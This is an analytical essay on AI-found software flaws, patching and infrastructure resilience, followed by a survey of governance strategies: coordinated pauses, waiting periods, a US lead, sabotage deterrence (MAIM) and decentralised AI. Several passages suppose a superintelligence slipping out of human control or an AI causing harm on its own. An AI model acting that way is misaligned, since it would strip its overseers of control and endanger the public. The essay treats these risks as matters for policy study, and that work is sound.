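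Between early September and November, Anthropic's public list of flaws grew by almost 12,000 to 37,966, but the number marked as fixed rose by only 15 to 217, according to Patrick Garrity in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). More than 1,600 entries on the list were duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports, classed six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine.

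The 217 fixes understate what Glasswing achieved. Garrity's own tracking found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice that number. The list also seems to cover only open-source scans, since its first total of 23,019 matches Anthropic's May figure for those. Companies can fix their own code much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and customers of Anthropic's security product patched over 2,100 in three weeks. But the 129,000 figure counts flaws discovered, so it does not show how many of them attackers can still use.

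Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws, and he took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders had fixed the others in time. The figure also leaves out most of the flaws on Anthropic's list, which are not public yet.

AI can both find flaws and write patches for them, but a bad patch may break a program or add a new flaw. The Hacker News cites a finding that AI introduced a security risk in about 44% of programming tasks. That figure covers AI-written code in general, so the rate may be much lower for careful patches by the best models. Anthropic's product requires a person to approve every patch.

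Human review is therefore still the bottleneck, and most of the available funding doesn't pay for it directly. In August Anthropic added $35 million for open-source security, but in credits for using Claude. Credits can pay for sorting reports and drafting fixes, but volunteers still have to read them in their spare time.

### What a patch gives away

A published patch can endanger people who have not installed it yet, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Attackers were already getting faster at using patches before such models existed. The security company Mandiant found that they took 63 days on average to exploit a newly patched flaw in 2018 and 2019, and five days in 2023. Verizon reported in 2024 that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using.

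Keeping a software flaw secret doesn't protect users if someone else can find it. Software companies that find a flaw usually give the product's maker 90 days before publishing the details, or wait about 45 days after a patch comes out so that users have time to install it. AI makes both waiting periods riskier.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes an example of a better approach. The security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Another company, Wiz, had found it independently. Over two months, PHP's maintainers prepared a fix while Cloudflare and others prepared protections that would be ready before the announcement. A company like Cloudflare sits between a website and its visitors, so it can block known attacks before the website's owner installs the fix.

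This reply to the objection is convincing for websites with such protection, but much less so for pump controllers or home routers, where the maker has to deliver the update and the owner has to install it. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let attackers impersonate banks' websites. The maintainers have patched it, but each device stays vulnerable until it gets the new version.

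In the meantime, Anthropic recommends the fairly ordinary steps of installing patches faster, requiring more than a password to log in, and keeping good records of network activity. Extra login checks and good records still help when a patch arrives late.

### Code without the most common flaws

Defenders can also prevent many security flaws by writing software in memory-safe languages such as Rust. Programs in the older languages C and C++ can accidentally read or write outside the memory set aside for a task, and attackers use such errors to take control of a machine. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have each found that about 70% of their serious security flaws were of this kind. Memory-safe languages check for these errors automatically and reject most of the faulty code before the program runs.

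The best evidence comes from Google's Android system. In 2019, memory errors made up 76% of its security flaws. By 2024, after Google had moved most new development to memory-safe languages, that share had fallen to 24%, and the number of memory errors per year had fallen from 223 to fewer than 50.

Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code. Its engineers found that flaws are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in older code. That suggested leaving old code alone and using a safer language only for new code. AI weakens the case for leaving old code alone. It can find flaws that people missed for decades, as it did in OpenBSD, so old code is less safe than it seemed. It also makes rewriting much cheaper, and Anthropic lists rebuilding old programs in memory-safe languages among the uses of Mythos Preview.

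A new version can introduce mistakes, and a power company would have to test it thoroughly before relying on it. Memory-safe languages also don't prevent other kinds of flaws. Attackers exploited two of the flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and neither was a memory error. One let them insert commands into a website's database, and the other let them forge proof that they had logged in. Most attacks that begin with a stolen password would work just as well against a program written in Rust.

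### Running without computers

Some attacks will succeed anyway, so critical services need a way to keep working. If a water company's computers are down for 20 days but its staff can deliver 80% of the normal supply by running the equipment manually, customers lose the equivalent of four days' water instead of 20.

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium maker, used this approach when ransomware hit it in March 2019. Workers at some plants switched to manual operation, and the company restored its systems from backups instead of paying the ransom. The attack still cost it roughly $70 million.

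In May 2021, the Conti gang locked the computers of Ireland's health service, and hospitals went back to paper and cancelled many appointments. The gang handed over the unlocking key for free within a week, but restoring all the systems took about four months. A later review by the accounting firm PwC found that the service had no rehearsed plan for losing all its systems at once. Backups and keys are much less useful if nobody has practised restoring systems in order of priority.

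Separating networks can keep attackers who break into office computers from reaching the machinery. Some plants use a one-way gateway, which lets readings out but physically cannot let commands in. It is one of the few defences that an AI can't defeat just by being more intelligent, but people often bypass it and carry data in by hand. The Stuxnet program reached an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection, probably on a USB stick. Separation also didn't prevent a shutdown at Colonial Pipeline, where the attackers had locked only office computers.

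Small utilities often can't afford any of this. Greig (2026) reports in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* that attackers have breached more than 100 American water utilities. The $10 million initiative, by Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute, offers free tools and training to up to 500 utilities, or about $20,000 for each. Utilities are eligible if their annual revenue is below $100 million, as it is for 97% of utilities. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, so the programme would reach only about 1% of them even if every place went to a water system.

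AI companies have promised more help. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised AI, training and technical support for essential services in the United States and abroad (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). In October, Anthropic started a programme that sends models and engineers to help protect power, water and transport systems. It admitted in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* that its partners' work finding flaws had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026).

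It is too early to judge these programmes' results, but they may not provide what utilities lack. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, quotes a description of such systems as hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix". A model can find a flaw in a 20-year-old controller, but the utility may have to buy a new controller and shut off the water to install it.

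Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky argue for a larger federal role in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026). They want stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help for small ones. Hands-on help seems better suited to a town whose water company has no security staff.

### Who decides who is protected

Private companies made most of these choices. Anthropic picked partners whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. For most of the organisations it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This approach favours large software makers over small-town utilities. All 11 launch partners were American.

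Anthropic can defend its choice of partners on practical grounds. Repairs to widely used software also protect users in countries with no partner, so with few places to offer, starting with such software probably protected more people than a lottery would have. The argument is weaker for specialised equipment that only a few utilities use, because it may never be examined by any of the partners.

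In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public organisations might eventually be the best home for such projects. By October, Anthropic and the US government were jointly reviewing applications for the company's highest level of access, but Anthropic could still withdraw anyone's access at its "sole discretion" if it saw a breach of its policies. Government involvement makes the process more accountable to Americans but does little for foreign defenders, who lost access in June because of an American order.

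Access has widened considerably since April. About 200 organisations had joined Glasswing by June, but Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will need the most advanced tools. A small water company in Malawi can now apply for Defense Access with a paid subscription and its registration details, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. If approved, the company could use Claude to investigate an intrusion or confirm a flaw, but not to stage a mock attack on its own pumps.

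## How fast to go, and who should hold the technology

Defenders can patch faster and practise working without computers, but they are preparing for AI that improves every few months. Governments and companies could also try to control how fast AI improves and who has the most advanced systems. Anthropic wants a way for all the leading developers to slow down together. OpenAI wants the United States to stay ahead and use its lead to build defences. Some strategists expect states to threaten one another's AI projects with sabotage. Goertzel wants to spread AI so widely that no company or government controls it.

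### Slowing down together

Recursive self-improvement is when an AI designs and trains its own successor without human help. In Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that this had not happened and might never happen, but that it could come before most institutions are ready.

Their evidence suggests that AI is better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. In one test, Claude had to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another test, Claude models suggested the next step in real research sessions. When the researcher had taken a wrong turn, a Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64%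 of the time. But when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Scientific American reported that Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, said the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train". His claim was easier to believe in June than after METR's November assessment of Anthropic.

Favaro and Clark want the world to be able to slow or pause frontier AI while safety research and institutions catch up. They think that if one company stopped alone, another would take the lead and little else would change. Several leading companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need proof that the others had stopped. The companies would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic expects it would join such a pause.

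A company can hide a training run much more easily than an army can hide a missile silo, and whoever cheats may win the race. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, discusses what inspectors could check. Miles Brundage would start with chips. Few companies make the most advanced ones, and large data centres use a lot of power, so outsiders can estimate how much computing a country has. It is harder to find out who is renting the computers and what they are doing with them.

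Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that full inspections would expose too many secrets, because armies and companies use much the same AI. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and mark military systems so others can recognise them. That might calm rival armies, but it would not stop a civilian laboratory from building a superintelligence.

As algorithms improve, inspectors also have to look for smaller clusters of chips. If the computing needed for a given result halves every nine months, as it did in image recognition, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 6,250 in three years. A pause would slow this trend only if companies stopped their research as well as their largest training runs.

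Any such agreement would also need to include China. Goldstein (2026) pointed out in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that Favaro and Clark never mention China, and he doubted that it would accept a pause while it was behind. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but governments can't use a hotline to verify that anyone has stopped training.

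### Anthropic's six-week delay

Dario Amodei warned about AI swarms and called for slower progress in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but he still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

He still wants mandatory outside testing and government power to block dangerous models. The law would also make companies assess the risks of each new frontier model, give independent evaluators roughly employee-level access, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

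Anthropic has started to follow parts of this plan on its own. It delayed pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). More than 100 employees are moving to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

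The delay will probably do little to slow AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small presumably mainly because Anthropic's research continues, so the model it starts training in January should be better than the one it would have started in November.

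Waiting periods would have a larger effect if companies applied them to every new model. The table combines Lifland's estimates with the superintelligence estimates in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Wait before a model can help improve its successors | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
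|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays add up over several generations of models, but researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they aren't independent evidence for one another. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". A 60-day wait would gain about four months by this estimate.

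Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The comparison is fair for the speed of AI progress, but less so for the six-week delay, which Anthropic made mainly for security. Time spent protecting a model's weights could prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. Under the earlier risk formula, extra time is worth having only if people use it to reduce the danger, and Anthropic has at least stated a use for this delay.

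Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that moving researchers to safety work is a sacrifice. Anthropic also acted alone, though it had written in its June report that this would achieve much less than a joint pause. Amodei thinks such steps set an example that pressures rivals to follow.

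Lifland thinks the world needs many years to make superintelligence safe, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to reach a deal with China, and resume as slowly as possible if the talks failed. Amodei believes that careful companies can make the risks very small while development continues.

American AI law could change soon. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and that their leaders have called for AI legislation. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, so a bill could pass Congress and still not become law.

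### Keeping a lead and building defences

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out two days before Anthropic's June report. OpenAI agreed that AI was beginning to speed up its own development, but proposed closer supervision rather than a pause, with elected governments deciding how fast to go.

OpenAI wants Congress to turn similar laws in California, New York and Illinois into a single federal law. Large developers would have to evaluate severe risks, hire outside auditors each year, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would examine the most capable models before public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead without penalty. Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block a release.

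The plan also relies on America having more computing power than its rivals. OpenAI calls this a safety strategy as well as an economic one, because it would let the government test and use frontier AI in an emergency. The government would tighten controls on chip exports and invest in more chips and electricity. It would also pay for better protection against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, so that defences improve faster than attacks.

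In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on the blueprint, a critic objected that the blueprint lists duties that must be carried out in order, without stating what has to be in place first. Mandatory testing, for example, requires experts, money and secure computers. OpenAI wants CAISI to have these before testing becomes mandatory, but the most dangerous models may arrive before CAISI is ready.

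Goertzel objects that even if a developer trains a model to favour defence, whoever holds the weights can undo the training. The user also decides what the model is used for, and that user may be the American military. He further argues that other countries will have the same capabilities within months, whoever leads.

Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. As with the adaptation buffer, such a lead protects only defenders who can patch in that time. To hold even this lead, American companies have to keep advancing, which makes it harder for them to stop if a model turns out to be unsafe.

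By September, OpenAI had moved closer to Anthropic's position. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, asked for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. He also said the company would put safety first if it could not meet its standards without slowing down. He still opposed using safety laws to restrict open-weight models in general, and said most of them compete on cost rather than at the frontier.

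### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to restrain one another, by force if necessary. A rival that builds superintelligence might lose control of it, which would endanger every country, or keep control and may be able to dominate everyone else. Other states therefore have a reason to stop the project by secretly sabotaging a training run or attacking a data centre. A government that expects this should decide not to race for dominance.

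They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep MAIM stable, they want states to explain how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside the centres. Their strategy also includes the plan Toner criticised for keeping AI from terrorists.

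Let q be the chance that sabotage stops a project, L the state's loss if it does, and G its gain if the project succeeds anyway. The threat should deter the state if:

q · L > (1 − q) · G

If q is 80%, the threat works even if the loss is only a little over a quarter of the gain. If q is 20%, the loss has to be more than four times the gain. A government that expects superintelligence to give it control of the world may not fear any loss that much.

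Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that an attack on a rival's AI sites is unlikely to succeed. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Spies would struggle to tell how close a rival was to superintelligence, and there is no obvious threshold for when to attack. A state might also respond to the threat of attack by racing faster, since a superintelligence could protect it from later attacks.

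His objection about the number of targets applies less to cyberattacks, which Hendrycks and colleagues also include. Spoiling one training run might be enough to delay a project, and AI is making such attacks easier. But the victim could restart the run from a saved copy, so the attacker might have to break in repeatedly.

Mistakes are a bigger problem. Suppose each of two states has a 2% chance per year of attacking because it wrongly concludes that the other is about to reach superintelligence. Over three years, the chance of at least one such attack is about 11%. Mazarr points out that under nuclear deterrence, each side knew it could retaliate after being hit, so neither had to strike first, whereas MAIM depends on a constant threat to strike first.

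The fear behind MAIM may also be exaggerated. James Fearon argues, in the same collection as Kreps and Brundage, that AGI won't make it safe to attack a country with nuclear weapons. The defender can disperse its weapons, add decoys and keep key systems offline, and the attacker can't test a perfect first strike in advance. But Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects AGI to give its rival a safe first strike might still attack.

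### Restraint, reassurance and resilience

Mazarr would replace the threat of sabotage with what he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and they could work together against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists with biological weapons. The United States would keep investing so that it didn't fall far behind, and it would watch foreign AI projects closely for early signs of misuse or loss of control.

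Most of the work would go into making society harder to damage. This includes protecting infrastructure, dispersing data centres, preparing for disasters and practising how to operate when some systems have failed. If a surprise attack can't destroy a country's ability to respond, its rivals have less to gain from launching one, and the country has less reason to attack first.

Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small, uneven steps. A system might become brilliant at software long before it could predict a war or develop a drug, and building factories and running clinical trials would still take time. As a result, no single advance would give one country overwhelming power. In this scenario, he expects the danger to come from a growing number of separate incidents, such as an attack on infrastructure or an AI that causes harm on its own.

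METR's November findings make the assumption harder to defend. If AI research speeds up so much that the transition takes less than a year, a small lead could become a large one before anyone notices. Mazarr accepts that states could be tempted to attack if there is a sudden threshold. Hardened infrastructure and tested backups would still be useful in that case, but states might break a promise not to attack within a week.

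### Whether speed could prevent a war

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain stage before AGI arrives. States can count a rival's missiles but can't see how good its AI is. Each may therefore assume the worst, build faster and decide to strike before it falls behind. She compares this stage to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba without knowing each other's limits.

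She thinks a fast and reasonably open path to AGI would shorten the time in which states have to guess. AGI might then help leaders avoid a crisis by forecasting how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. If rivals' systems produced similar forecasts, leaders would be less likely to misread one another.

Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. A wait that long now looks unlikely, so the period of uncertainty before AGI may be short anyway. But the uncertainty would continue after AGI, because rivals would then have to guess how close the others were to superintelligence. Her argument is therefore also a reason to get through the transition period quickly.

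Her case also depends on rivals being open enough that they can follow each other's progress, for instance through published tests and estimates of computing power. She admits that a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't.

Brundage considers the AI race itself the danger. AI companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people.

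One of his fears is a "flash war", in which automated weapons could react to one another and start a war before any leader understood why. Automated trading behaved similarly in the 2010 flash crash, when it helped push American share prices down sharply within minutes. A hotline would be too slow to stop a flash war unless both sides had prepared for such a crisis.

Both want more openness, but they disagree about whether a race would allow it. The evidence so far favours Brundage. Anthropic kept much of METR's evidence secret, and a military laboratory would have even more to hide. Without openness, a faster race might shorten the period in which leaders have to guess, but it would also give them less time to correct a wrong guess.

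### Spreading AI beyond anyone's control

Goertzel thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are each acting on only one factor in a complicated system. In his 2026 post, he identified seven conditions that determine whether open or closed AI is safer, and argued that his design does well on them. The design combines a network of computers that has no central owner with Hyperon, an AI system that joins neural networks with logical reasoning and evolving programs.

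| Condition | Question | What Goertzel expects from his design |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does AGI need giant data centres that governments can watch? | No, ordinary computers will do |
| Observability | Can people see what the AI is doing? | Yes, they can read its steps of reasoning |
| Takeoff | Will it improve gradually or suddenly? | Unknown, but people could follow each change |
| Forkability | Can someone take a copy and use it alone? | They can copy the code but not the network |
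| Lead-scaling | Will the shared network stay ahead of a copy? | Yes, because more people and machines improve it |
| Offense–defense | Does an early advantage help attackers or defenders more? | Many people can look for threats and share repairs |
| Stewardship | Are the people in charge well-meaning and competent? | Members share control, with limits on what they can do |

The right-hand column describes what he hopes to build. He says his team is "not far from" systems that beat the large companies' models in important practical ways, but the team has not yet built an AGI. If he is right that AGI can run on ordinary computers, inspectors could not verify a pause by watching data centres, and tracking advanced chips would not keep AGI from terrorists. His network may lack the computing power to keep up if AGI needs more than ordinary computers.

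Wikipedia shows how his idea about copying might work. Anyone can copy its articles, but a copy soon falls behind because it doesn't come with the people who keep correcting them. But an old copy of Wikipedia still answers most questions. Similarly, someone could still use an old copy of an AI to attack a hospital, because an attacker only needs an AI that can get past a particular target's defenses.

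Goertzel concedes much of this. He writes that a group might be able to make a devastating bioweapon using an AGI with a tenth of the network's general intelligence. He also accepts that a state could rebuild much of the network's advantage for itself, and that if votes are weighted by stake, the largest holders could take control of the system. He has plans for all three problems but no proven solution to the last.

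He also says openly that he has a stake in the outcome. SingularityNET raised about $36 million in 2017 by selling a cryptocurrency, and such tokens tend to gain value when more people use the network behind them. His argument could still be right, but it unsurprisingly favours the product he has spent years building. The same caution applies to OpenAI, which would benefit from more American chips and electricity, and to Anthropic, which is asking for rules it already partly follows.

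### Attacks by small groups

Hendrycks and colleagues also want to stop AI from spreading, because a threat to bomb data centres does not deter a criminal gang that rents a few machines. But once a model's weights are published, keeping track of chips can at most limit how many copies a group can run. Kreps's forecasts would help even less, because they are meant for governments that want to avoid a war.

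A pause would stop new dangers from appearing but would not immediately stop existing ones from spreading. Suppose the leading AI developers pause in January, and developers of open-weight models, who are six months behind, continue until they catch up. Attackers get January's best capabilities in July. A power utility that had them in January and needs a year to patch its systems is exposed from July until the following January. After that, it is safe from those capabilities, and attackers have nothing stronger. Without the pause, they would have had something stronger before the utility finished patching. But if the open-weight developers never join the pause, they overtake the leading developers and the benefit disappears.

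Brundage would extend the period in which only a few closed models can help attackers. Companies would have to test how much an open-weight model adds to what criminals can already do, and warn others before releasing dangerous capabilities. Like Toner's buffer, the extra time only helps if society uses it to prepare.

Resilience is the most dependable defense against small groups, because a tested backup works against any attacker, though backups are much less useful in biology. OpenAI includes resilience, and Mazarr builds his strategy around it. It is the slowest defense to put in place, and Mazarr does not explain what it would cost or which systems should come first.

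### What poorer countries would get

None of these strategies focuses on the poorest countries, which Favaro and Clark do not discuss. Goertzel objects that under a pause the United States, already rich and powerful, would be asking poorer countries to give up technology that was making them better off. This objection would be serious if a pause covered the use of existing AI, but a pause on training new frontier models would leave a clinic in Malawi with the tools it already had.

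Slowing AI development would also give workers more time before AI took their jobs. But a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the automation of white-collar work by only about five months, even by the higher estimate, and a country can't build a new export industry that quickly. A pause of several years could help substantially, but it would also postpone any medicines and cheap goods that superintelligence might bring, and the people who need those most live in poorer countries.

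OpenAI's plan would help poorer countries mainly through repairs to software that everyone uses and the money it has promised for essential services abroad. These countries would depend on American companies and on the American government's permission, which foreign users lost for 18 days in June. Tighter chip controls could also make it harder for them to run their own AI, depending on which countries the rules covered.

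Hendrycks and Mazarr focus mainly on the United States and China, but a conflict between the two would affect other countries as well. It could interrupt the supply of chips from Taiwan, and a country that hosted a superpower's data centre might become a target. The promises of restraint that Mazarr proposes would reduce that danger at little cost to poorer countries. His resilience programme is for the United States, so poorer countries would have to pay for their own.

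Goertzel's network has the most obvious appeal for them, because people could join and sell AI services with ordinary computers. It would suit the programmers he hired in Addis Ababa much better than a farmer without electricity. The people who owned the computers or sold the services would earn the money, and Goertzel does not explain in his post how any of it would reach families who did neither.
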